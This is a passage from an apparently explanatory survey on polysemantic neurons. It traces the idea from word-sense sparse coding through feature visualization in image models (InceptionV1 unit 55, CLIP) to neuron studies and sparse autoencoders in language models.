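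The second test used real ambiguous words. Arora and colleagues estimated a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, and measured how close the word's own vector came to some weighted sum of them. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76. A random vector in 300 dimensions would score about 0.1 against three senses, though this comparison favors the result because real word vectors are far from random.

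The formula alone is not enough to find a word's senses, because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others. Arora and colleagues solved this by making all words share one list of about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and allowing each word at most five of them. The vector for a word w is then v_w = α_{w,1}A₁ + … + α_{w,m}A_m + η_w, where the A's are the m shared directions, at most five of the α's are nonzero, and η_w is the error. In this technique, called sparse coding, a computer searches for the directions and weights that minimize the total squared error. It works because a direction for clothing has to be useful for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie", which rules out most of the arbitrary ways of splitting up the vector for "tie".

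For "tie" the method found five directions. The closest words include "trousers" and "blouse" for the first, "season" and "teams" for the second, "scoreline" and "goalless" for the third, "wires" and "cables" for the fourth, and "operatic" and "soprano" for the fifth. The opera direction looks like a mistake, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last one or two directions are often wrong. The second and third seem to split the sporting sense, so the method raises the same problem lexicographers face in deciding how finely to separate senses. Arora and colleagues also tested the method by having it pick four senses from 20 candidates for each ambiguous word. About 65% of its picks were right, and it found about 75% of the true senses, roughly as well as non-native English speakers.

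Arora and colleagues studied word vectors and did not claim that any single number in a vector has a meaning. There is also no sign that the name for neurons came from their work. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* cites a well-known paper on word vectors, but not theirs. However, interpretability researchers later used very similar mathematics on neurons. A list of 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space is an example of what these researchers call superposition, although Arora and colleagues use the word simply to mean a weighted sum. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few items from a long learned list, produces a sum of the same form, with the activations in place of v_w. The main difference is that a word's vector always contains all its senses in fixed proportions, while a layer's activations change with every input.

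### Polysemy or homonymy?

By the linguists' definitions, the cat-and-car neuron is closer to a homonym than to a polysemous word, because its triggers are unrelated. The table compares the two sets of terms.

| What it has | Linguists' term for a word | Term for a neuron in *Zoom In* |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | monosemous | pure |
| Several related meanings | polysemous | multifaceted |
| Several unrelated meanings | homonymous | polysemantic (a special case of multifaceted) |

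The "multi-use" features of 2019 are closer to polysemy as linguists use the term. The baseball detector responds to sharks because a ball's stitching looks like teeth, and a resemblance also links the two senses of "mouth".

Words and neurons may become ambiguous in opposite ways. A word usually gains a sense when people extend it to something similar or closely associated. Olah and colleagues suggest that a network can store information about cars on its dog neurons because cars and dogs seldom appear together, which lets a later layer tell which one is present. If they are right, networks should tend not to combine in one neuron the closely associated things that metonymy joins in one word, so anyone who took the comparison with polysemy literally would look for the wrong pairs.

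The comparison works better for how ambiguity is resolved. A later layer can use other neurons to tell cats from cars, much as a listener uses the surrounding words to choose a sense. But context resolves polysemous and homonymous words equally well, so this similarity gives no reason to prefer one name over the other.

A neuron's triggers add up in a way that has no good parallel in language. Weak signs of a cat and a car together can activate the invented neuron as much as strong signs of a cat do, but a sentence that hints at both a fish and a guitar doesn't give "bass" a stronger meaning. *What Are Polysemantic Neurons* compares the resulting confusion of signals to synaesthesia, a condition in which one kind of perception sets off another, so that a person might see colours when hearing music.

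Many people use "polysemy" loosely for any multiplicity of meaning, and in that sense "polysemantic neuron" is accurate. Arora and colleagues use "polysemy" loosely too. They describe their invented words as artificial polysemous words, although each one combines two words picked at random, which a linguist would call homonymy. The term misleads only readers who know the narrower sense and expect a neuron's triggers to be related.

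### Whether the meanings are really separate

Others might object that many of these neurons have just one meaning, so neither "polysemantic" nor "homonymous" is right. Some neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the language model GPT-2, seem to respond to a single abstract idea that takes many forms, such as a group of performers or the closing remarks of a sales email. Another responds to both cooking instructions and erotic stories, which seem unrelated but are both about physical pleasure and tend to mention cream. Someone whose language had separate words for a garden gate and a gate for cars might likewise think the English word "gate" had two meanings, when English speakers see only one.

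On this view, neurons represent basic ideas, and the network combines them into more specific ones. It might represent the Golden Gate Bridge by activating, at the same time, neurons for suspension bridges, San Francisco and the colour orange. "Compositional" or "agglutinative" would then be better terms than "polysemantic". Linguists call a language agglutinative if it builds long words from parts that each have a fixed meaning. The Turkish *evlerimde*, "in my houses", consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-im* (my) and *-de* (in).

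But these terms describe how a network builds a concept out of several neurons, which is closer to Hinton's question than to the question of what a single neuron means. Each part of *evlerimde* has one meaning, so an "agglutinative" network would have monosemantic neurons. If the GPT-2 XL neurons are like that, they were never polysemantic, and the word is wrong only for them. The cat-and-car neuron would still need a name, because nobody has identified a basic idea that it contributes to both cats and cars.

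It is also unclear how similar two triggers must be to count as one idea. If triggers vary in relatedness as word senses do, some pairs, plausibly including recipes and erotica, will be neither clearly one idea nor clearly two. People could then agree on everything that activates the neuron but disagree on whether to call it polysemantic.

The more serious difficulty is that an observer can nearly always find a link after seeing the examples. Cats and cars are both sleek, and both make a humming noise. Such a link is of little use unless it correctly predicts what else activates the neuron. If sleekness were the explanation, the neuron should also respond to dolphins and polished shoes, and respond less to a fluffy kitten or a boxy van. If neither prediction holds, sleekness is something people noticed in the pictures and does not explain the neuron's response.

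The same approach could settle what the recipe-and-erotica neuron responds to. If it represents physical pleasure, it should fire on descriptions of hot baths and massages. If it detects the word "cream", it should fire on a paint catalogue that lists cream as a wall colour, but not on recipes and love scenes that don't contain the word. The word-detector explanation is worth checking because *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that many word-detecting neurons in GPT-2 respond to a word regardless of its sense. If the neuron fires on neither the baths nor the paint, but still fires on recipes and erotica that share no vocabulary, the case for two separate meanings becomes much stronger.

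## Single neurons examined in image models

Researchers first examined individual neurons closely in image networks, where anyone can look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and judge what they have in common, though this can be difficult. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that if a neuron fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, you can't tell from the photograph whether it is responding to the bird or the branch.

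*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), a paper on locating objects in photographs, gives an early example. It shows the 16 image regions that most activated each of several units, and one unit responds to both dog faces and arrays of dots. This unit may simply detect dots, since a dog's eyes and nose can look like three dark dots on a pale background.

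### Neurons and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether single neurons are the right place to look for meaning. Let φ(x) be the list of activations that an image x produces in one layer. The usual method looks for the images that maximize φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ is a vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the product is the activation of neuron i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, which makes the product a random weighted sum of every neuron in the layer. If each neuron had its own meaning and the sum mixed hundreds of them, you would expect the images that maximize the sum to have little in common.

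Random directions in the space of activations looked about as meaningful as individual neurons. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the images that most activated one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers saw the same pattern in AlexNet, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space rather than in individual neurons. Some of their labels already listed alternatives, such as one that described a digit neuron as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one.

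However, they judged the images by eye and did not measure how often each kind of direction looked meaningful. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the comparison on AlexNet with an automatic score. It applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, which keeps all the information but makes each new axis a mixture of the old neurons. The rotation lowered the score significantly, whereas it should have made no difference if neurons were no more meaningful than other directions. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did, which fits both results. Neurons are therefore more likely to be meaningful than random directions, but this doesn't imply that each neuron has only one meaning.

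### Dog faces and flowers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built a program that displays a network's activations live while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. Their network was nearly identical to AlexNet. Its fifth layer has 256 channels, each a 13 × 13 grid of activations.

The nine training images that most activated channel 151 all showed human faces. In tests with the live program, the channel also responded to a cat's face and to lions in a photograph. ImageNet has no category for faces, so the network had presumably learned to detect them because they help it recognise other things. Human, cat and lion faces are all kinds of face, so this channel is multifaceted but not polysemantic.

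Channel 2 is a better candidate. It responded most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. None of its top nine images contained a flower, so a researcher who relied on them would have called it a dog-face detector. The flowers did partly appear in the artificial images that Yosinski and colleagues made by feature visualization, which works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise and keep the network's weights fixed.
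2. Run the image through the network and record the neuron's activation, a(x).
3. Calculate ∂a/∂x, which gives the effect on the activation of a small change in each pixel's colour.
4. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Make the image slightly more natural, for example by blurring it, and return to step 2.

Each pass replaces the image x with r(x + η ∂a/∂x), where η is the step size and r is the correction in the last step. The procedure stops after a set number of passes or when the activation is high enough. Training uses the same kind of derivatives but changes the weights instead of the images.

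Without the correction r, called regularization, the procedure usually finds a fine-grained noise pattern that excites the neuron but looks like nothing in a real photograph. Yosinski and colleagues reduced extreme pixel values and blurred the image. *Feature Visualization* also describes shifting, rotating or rescaling the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes remain. Heavier regularization produces more realistic pictures but makes it harder to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the correction.

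For a neuron with two triggers, such as the invented cat-and-car neuron from the first section, the procedure may draw only a cat, only a car or a blend of the two. The result depends on the starting noise and on which trigger is easier to draw.

### One picture for each cluster

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) changed the starting image to obtain separate pictures. They used CaffeNet, another close relative of AlexNet. For a neuron inside the network, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most and recorded the activations of the neuron's whole layer for each one, which in the sixth layer is 4,096 numbers per image. They compressed each image's activations to 50 numbers and then to two, keeping similar images close together, and divided the resulting map into clusters, usually ten. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the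 centre of each cluster and ran feature visualization from that blurry average instead of from noise.

This worked well for the neurons in the network's last layer, each of which stands for one ImageNet category. The "grocery store" neuron produced separate pictures of rows of fruit, a cashier and the front of a shop. These all belong to one idea, as expected for a neuron trained to detect a single category. Nguyen and colleagues also tried starting from an average of two different images of the same category. The result usually resembled one or the other, not a hybrid.

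Neurons in the sixth and seventh layers behaved differently. The 15 images that most activated neuron 22 of the sixth layer included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so the neuron seemed to detect "something underwater". But the clusters from the full 1,000 images also contained bells, human faces and trucks. Feature visualization produced nearly the same picture from every starting cluster, and it looked like a turtle wearing goggles. Visualizations of another neuron repeatedly showed a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

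The researchers considered that the clusters might not have been pure, that the neuron might really combine different concepts, or that it might respond to a round outline like a pair of goggles, which most of the images contained. They then used two methods that highlight the pixels responsible for an activation. One gave results too noisy to interpret. The other highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also those of a bell, people's heads and car wheels. This is consistent with a neuron that detects round outlines, but also with one that detects several kinds of object, since highlighting an outline is a natural way to mark an object. They concluded that it was unclear what the neuron detects.

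*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites these experiments as an early source for polysemanticity. They were an early report of neurons that seem to mix unrelated things, but Nguyen and colleagues left open whether the mixture was real. The recurring hybrid picture does not settle the question, because it could come from a neuron that adds up evidence for turtles and evidence for goggles or from one that detects only round outlines.

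### Unit 55 of mixed4e

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of the layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* found it in 2017 by optimizing several pictures at once and adding a diversity term, a score that falls when the pictures resemble one another. This is a simpler way to obtain varied pictures than choosing different starting images.

To calculate the term, they ran each picture through the network and computed a table G, called a Gram matrix, from the channels of one layer. The entry for channels i and j multiplies their activations at each position in the picture and adds up the products:

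G_{i,j} = Σ_{x,y} layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

Here x and y are the coordinates of a position. The entry is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term then compares the tables of every pair of pictures a and b:

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} vec(G_a)·vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

vec(G) is the table written out as one long list of numbers, and the fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Because of the minus sign, maximizing C together with the neuron's activation pushes the pictures apart.

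For example, suppose a layer has only two positions and two channels, one for fur and one for metal. The fur channel's activations are 2 and 1 in picture A and 1 and 2 in picture B, and the metal channel's are zero in both. Both pictures have a fur-with-fur entry of 2² + 1² = 5 and zeros elsewhere, so their similarity is 1. Picture C has metal activations of 1 and 2 and no fur. Its only nonzero entry is metal-with-metal, so its similarity to A and B is 0. The term therefore rewards replacing fur with metal but not moving the fur to another part of the picture. The idea comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of another picture.

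The diversity term can correct a label that is too narrow. An ordinary feature visualization of unit 143 in an earlier layer, mixed4a, seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with both eyes. With the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly detects fur texture. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

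The varied pictures for unit 55 suggested that it responds to unrelated things. The 2017 caption lists cats, foxes and cars, while the 2020 essay *Zoom In* lists cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The lists differ because people wrote them by looking at pictures, with no obvious rule for when a pointed, furry face is a fox's or when legs need their own entry. The unit counts as polysemantic on either list, because both include cars as well as animals.

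Olah and colleagues argue that the response is not explained by some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, consider one candidate, the resemblance between a cat's eyes and a car's lights. If the neuron detected that resemblance, feature visualization would need to draw only two bright round shapes. Instead, some pictures contain a coherent cat's head with whiskers, and others contain the chrome and corners of a car. Whiskers and chrome would not help the neuron detect bright round shapes, so Goh and colleagues conclude that it really computes "cat or car".

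The argument is strong against the neuron responding to any one small shared detail, but less conclusive against shared properties in general. One weakness is that details usually appear in an artificial picture because they raise the neuron's activation, but the diversity term can also add details because they make one picture different from the others. *Feature Visualization* warns that this can introduce unrelated objects such as eyes. The article therefore prints photographs from the dataset beside the artificial pictures. If photographs of cars also activate the neuron strongly, the diversity term cannot be the reason cars appear in the artificial pictures.

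A shared property might also explain part of the response. *TinyEmo* (2024), a paper on models that recognise emotions in images, examines a neuron whose top ten images mostly showed babies and cats, all with their mouths open. Editing a picture of a cat to close its mouth reduced the neuron's activation from 3.29 to 1.84, or by 44%. The open mouth therefore caused part of the response, but more than half remained. Similarly, removing the headlights from a photograph of a car, or the eyes from one of a cat, would show how much of unit 55's response depends on them. Dividing the unit's response according to its incoming connections, as researchers later did in ResNet-50, could provide stronger evidence that the two triggers are separate.

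Still, the most plausible interpretation is that the neuron responds to two separate things, cats and cars, because no single property proposed so far accounts for whiskers, furry legs and chrome together. This interpretation also fits the layers just before mixed4e, where the network spreads information about cars over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

### Balls, Spider-Man and words that look alike

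Other neurons with varied triggers do have a unifying idea. One example is the ball neuron from the first section, which is unit 9 of mixed5a, a later layer of InceptionV1. The diversity term brings out several kinds of ball, but it doesn't guarantee that different kinds, such as footballs and golf balls, will appear in separate pictures. Clustering photographs could separate them more naturally, but it reveals less about how the neuron would respond to unfamiliar images.

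Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. They found neurons that respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing, and called them "multimodal". Neuron 244, near the end of one version of CLIP, responds to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and images of the written word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

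They compare CLIP's Spider-Man neuron with a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Feucht and Bau advise caution about this comparison. CLIP has to represent what pictures are about to match them with captions, so it isn't surprising that it can recognise Spider-Man in different forms, although it is surprising that one neuron accounts for so much of this ability. The interpretation of the Halle Berry neuron is also disputed.

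Neuron 244 responds to both spiders and Spider-Man, which are linked by cultural knowledge because a spider and a man in a red costume look nothing alike. A linguist would probably call the link closer to polysemy than to homonymy, because the character is named after the animal.

One of CLIP's neurons responds to piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that activating this neuron can make CLIP classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank. This suggests that later parts of the system treat both triggers as signs of money, but it is weak evidence that the neuron has a single meaning, because the pasted baseball that made InceptionV1 mistake a grey whale for a shark worked through a mixed neuron in much the same way.

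Goh and colleagues studied a "Donald Trump" neuron in CLIP more carefully, looking beyond its strongest responses. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them into categories by hand. Among images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. At lower activations, the neuron also fired for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. The same analysis of unit 55 would show whether cats and cars activate it equally, or whether one appears only at lower activations.

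CLIP also contains neurons with apparently unrelated triggers, but many of these triggers have similar spellings. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined". The words look alike when CLIP reads them in an image, but the neuron also responds to other things associated with each meaning, and these have nothing in common. A photograph of an actor, for example, does not resemble one of a dinosaur. It is therefore hard to say whether the neuron has one meaning or several.

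Goh and colleagues suggest that conjoined neurons may be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart, or that combining the meanings might help the network fit more features into its neurons. They accept that the links could be coincidences, because each concept has many aspects and some are bound to overlap.

### More recent cases

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) offers a way to separate a neuron's meanings. It clusters the neuron's top images, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done, but uses the clusters to find directions in the layer's activations rather than as starting points for new pictures. In one image network, neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports, and three of its top images mainly show a net-like pattern. The method found two directions for this neuron, each of which responded cleanly to one of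 the concepts. It found only one for neuron 16, which detects elliptical shapes. The two directions for neuron 35 show that the layer can distinguish the two groups of images, but the neuron may still be responding to something they share, such as nets, which might appear both in pictures of sport and around bags of fruit.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (ICLR 2025) describes neurons by their effects instead of by what activates them. It traces each neuron's influence through later components called attention heads to CLIP's final output. It then summarises that influence as a single direction in the space CLIP uses for both pictures and text, and expresses the direction as a combination of a few short descriptions. The descriptions for one neuron often name unrelated concepts, and the paper's example is ships and cars. This supports the earlier findings with a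 different method, but the example is not ideal, since ships and cars are both vehicles and a neuron that responds to them could be as coherent as the one for balls.

The same paper reports that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. In a collection of 50,000 images, that could still be nearly 1,000, far more than the 9 or 15 that people usually inspect.

### From examples to frequency

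One convincing polysemantic neuron is enough to refute the claim that every neuron has a single meaning, and unit 55 is probably one. Similar reports from CaffeNet and CLIP make it unlikely that polysemantic neurons occur only in InceptionV1, although some of the reported neurons may respond to a single feature that nobody has identified.

These examples don't show how common polysemantic neurons are, because researchers select neurons that illustrate a point. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, say they picked the neurons in their main illustration by hand to show variety. A neuron that responds to an odd mixture is more likely to appear in a paper than another fur detector, which would make polysemantic neurons seem more common than they are. But a neuron whose second trigger never appears among its top images will look like a detector for one thing, as channel 2 could have, and this would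 make polysemantic neurons seem rarer than they are.

Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer. They judged 38 interpretable, nine polysemantic with interpretable facets, and three uninterpretable so far. If the sample was random, the nine polysemantic neurons imply that roughly 7% to 29% of the layer's neurons are polysemantic, and the share could be higher if any of the three uninterpretable ones are too. The estimate covers only one layer and depends on the researchers' judgment of the pictures.

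## Single neurons examined in language models

Language models also have neurons that respond to unrelated things. These are harder to recognise than a neuron in an image model that fires on cats and cars, because you have to read each passage of text and work out which words activated the neuron, whereas you can take in several photographs at a glance.

### Where the neurons are

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each token's vector separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. If the vector has d numbers, the MLP usually has 4d neurons, each with d incoming and d outgoing weights. The MLP then has 8d² weights, about twice as many as attention.

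The formula for an MLP in the first section is equivalent to a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

Here x is the token's vector, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, vᵢ is the list of its outgoing weights and b is a bias. Whenever neuron i fires, it adds a multiple of the same vector vᵢ. A neuron that fires for both Korean text and academic citations therefore adds a vector in the same direction for both, and other neurons have to correct whatever is wrong for the current text.

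A neuron's activation can depend on all the text up to the current token, because attention has already brought in information from earlier tokens. In the sentence "I love dogs", a neuron has one activation after "I", another after "I love" and a third after "I love dogs".

Feature visualization is hard to adapt to text. A computer can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the neuron fires more, but it can only replace a word with a different one. Some researchers have tried to generate texts that excite a neuron, but most look for such texts in existing documents, where many of the words may have nothing to do with the activation.

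The range of possible triggers is also wider. A language model trained on web text uses the same neurons for novels, code, legal notices and dozens of languages, so a neuron's second trigger could appear in a kind of document that nobody thought to check.

### Several patterns per neuron

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues looked for patterns in the text that activated individual neurons in a model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and computed each one's activation for every prefix of every sentence in the training text. For each of the 160 neurons, a graduate student read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and noted every pattern that occurred in at least three.

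The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the examples fitted some pattern. In the lower nine layers most patterns were superficial, often just a shared last word. One neuron in the first layer fired on text that ended in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common in the upper layers, where one neuron fired partway through a range of times, as in "between 3 pm and 7", and another fired on text about television shows. Deleting the last word of an example changed activations more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

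The patterns counted in the average of 3.6 can be related in meaning. Geva and colleagues printed all 25 examples for one neuron in the fifth layer, and 21 of them end in the word "press". The student recorded two patterns, one for text that ends in "press" and one for text about the news media. The examples include players who press a button, press conferences and a wrestling move called a gorilla press. Most of the examples fit a neuron that detects the word "press" in any sense, like the word-form detectors in GPT-2. One example ends in "news", which suggests some sensitivity to meaning. The other three fit neither pattern, and two of them end in "switched". These three could be signs of another trigger or noise, but 25 examples are too few to tell.

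A neuron's outgoing weights provide a partial check on such labels, because they show which next words the neuron makes more likely. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron promoted most matched the next word in the example that activated it most strongly up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. This is strong evidence that some neurons connect a pattern to the word that follows it, but it confirms the pattern for only a small minority of neurons. Neurons also rarely act alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons.

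### A different meaning in each dataset

Geva and colleagues took all their examples from Wikipedia. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the choice of text can change what a neuron seems to mean. They studied BERT, a language model from Google, and began with neuron 221 of its last layer. The table shows what the sentences that activated this neuron most strongly had in common in each of three collections.

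| Source of the sentences | Common pattern in the strongest examples |
|---|---|
| Questions on the website Quora | The meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | An event introduced by its date |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone using only one of these sources would have found a clear label for the neuron that seemed well supported. To test how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, mixed with sets of random sentences that weren't identified as random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, but in only 14% of the random ones. Across four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

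These neurons may look polysemantic because of how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction are often close neighbours and may share a topic even if the neuron does not respond to it. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so each supplies a different group of neighbours. Random directions in the space produced patterns 82% of the time, about as often as neurons, which supports this explanation.

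A few unusual sentences also recurred across neurons. One question about a lyric in a Dr. Dre song was among the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 56 neurons, so it reveals little about any one of them. However, the changing patterns persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

Some neurons were consistently associated with particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of word-neuron pairs, far more than chance would produce.

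The study is weaker evidence about neurons in MLPs, because its "neurons" are the 768 components of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token. People often use this vector to summarise the whole sentence. As the first section explained, there is less reason to expect such components to have individual meanings, so it is not surprising that random directions did as well as they did.

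### Dedicated and mixed neurons in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied MLP neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a large collection of books, web pages, scientific papers and code. The researchers chose more than 100 features of text and searched for the neurons that represent them, rather than picking a neuron and trying to interpret it.

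Sparse probing starts with tokens that people or programs have labelled for a feature, such as whether the text is French. Researchers then train a simple classifier to predict the label from at most k neurons in a layer. The classifier multiplies each of the k activations by a weight, adds the products and turns the sum into a probability. With k = 1, the method finds the neuron that best predicts the feature. If one neuron predicts it badly but three predict it well, the model may have spread the feature over several neurons.

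Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They looked for neurons that fire on the whole phrase but not on other phrases that share one of its words. Many individual neurons did this almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. For instance, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (probably the start of "International Covenant").

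A group of polysemantic neurons can still identify a phrase. Three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model fired on "social security", but each also fired on other things, sometimes more strongly. For example, each neuron might have an activation of 2 for "social security" and 4 for some other phrase that does not activate the other two. No single neuron's activation would then identify "social security", but the three activations would add up to 6 for that phrase and only 4 for each of the others. In the real model, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested. This works because only one phrase can end at a given token, so the neurons never have to represent two phrases at once.

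Neurons that jointly represent something can still each have one meaning, like the fur, flight and water units in the earlier example. The "social security" neurons are different because the researchers observed them firing on unrelated phrases.

The same models also contain neurons that seem to have a single function. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire almost only on French, on code in the programming language Go, or on US patent documents. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" only in Go, though the word is a command in many programming languages. When the researchers set such a neuron to zero, the model became worse at predicting that kind of text and hardly changed on other text. This is better evidence than a list of examples because it shows what the model uses the neuron for.

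Removing one neuron increased the average prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. One possible reason is that larger models divide a broad feature among several neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting in online posts.

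Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic but emphasise that this is extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. These exceptions fit the general idea of each neuron, but researchers could easily miss a rare, unrelated trigger among billions of tokens.

Several initial labels were wrong or too narrow. Neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports responded to anything about those sports, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 would mean no errors. But in ordinary text, fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section headings. It scored well because the test compared titles with random tokens from other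 parts of the papers, which seldom include headings. This neuron probably has one coherent meaning, but the score would be just as misleading if the remaining activations were on something unrelated.

### A neuron for citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a much smaller model. They trained a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

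All four are hard to unite under a single idea, and this neuron has become a common language-model counterpart to the cat-and-car unit. To meet the stricter 2026 definition in the first section, someone would also have to show that changing the neuron's activations affects how the model handles at least two of the four. Other neurons in the model respond to things that are easier to connect. One responds to several non-English languages, and another to program code, labels in web pages, parts of web addresses and base64, a way of writing any kind of data with 64 ordinary characters. The first could be called a foreign-language neuron, although that label would not help you predict which language a given text is in.

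Bricken and colleagues thought the model might represent many features as combinations of neurons, and they used a sparse autoencoder to look for these combinations. It is a small network that learns from the activations of another network, as follows:

1. Run text through the language model and record x, the list of 512 activations at one token.
2. Compute f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ), a longer list of numbers. In the main experiment there were 4,096, and most should be zero for any one token.
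3. Compute x̂ = W_d f + b_d, an attempt to reconstruct the original 512 activations. Each column of the matrix W_d is a direction, and f gives the amount of each direction to add.
4. Calculate the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆). The first part measures the error in the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty that grows with the numbers in f.
5. Adjust the matrices Wₑ and W_d and the biases bₑ and b_d slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with other tokens.

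The penalty encourages the autoencoder to use few directions at a time. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4 on a Korean token, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can write the activations as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, but the numbers in f add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the autoencoder uses the single direction. Every direction has length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the numbers smaller.

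The autoencoder is trained only on activations, without descriptions of the text, so people have to interpret each learned direction afterwards, just as they would a neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained it on about eight billion lists of activations. Four times during training, they reset directions that had stopped activating so that they could represent something useful.

One learned direction responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the direction is active. Holding the direction at a high value made the model produce Arabic script. No neuron corresponds to this direction. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples contained it. A researcher who looked only at neurons would probably conclude that the model had no specific representation of Arabic.

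For a broader comparison of neurons with learned directions, a rater judged 412 ranges of activation from 162 neurons and directions without knowing which was which. Each range received an interpretability score of up to 14, which combined the rater's confidence in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted the examples and the neuron's or direction's effects on the next word. The median score was 12 for the learned directions and 0 for the neurons, which means that the rater could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron.

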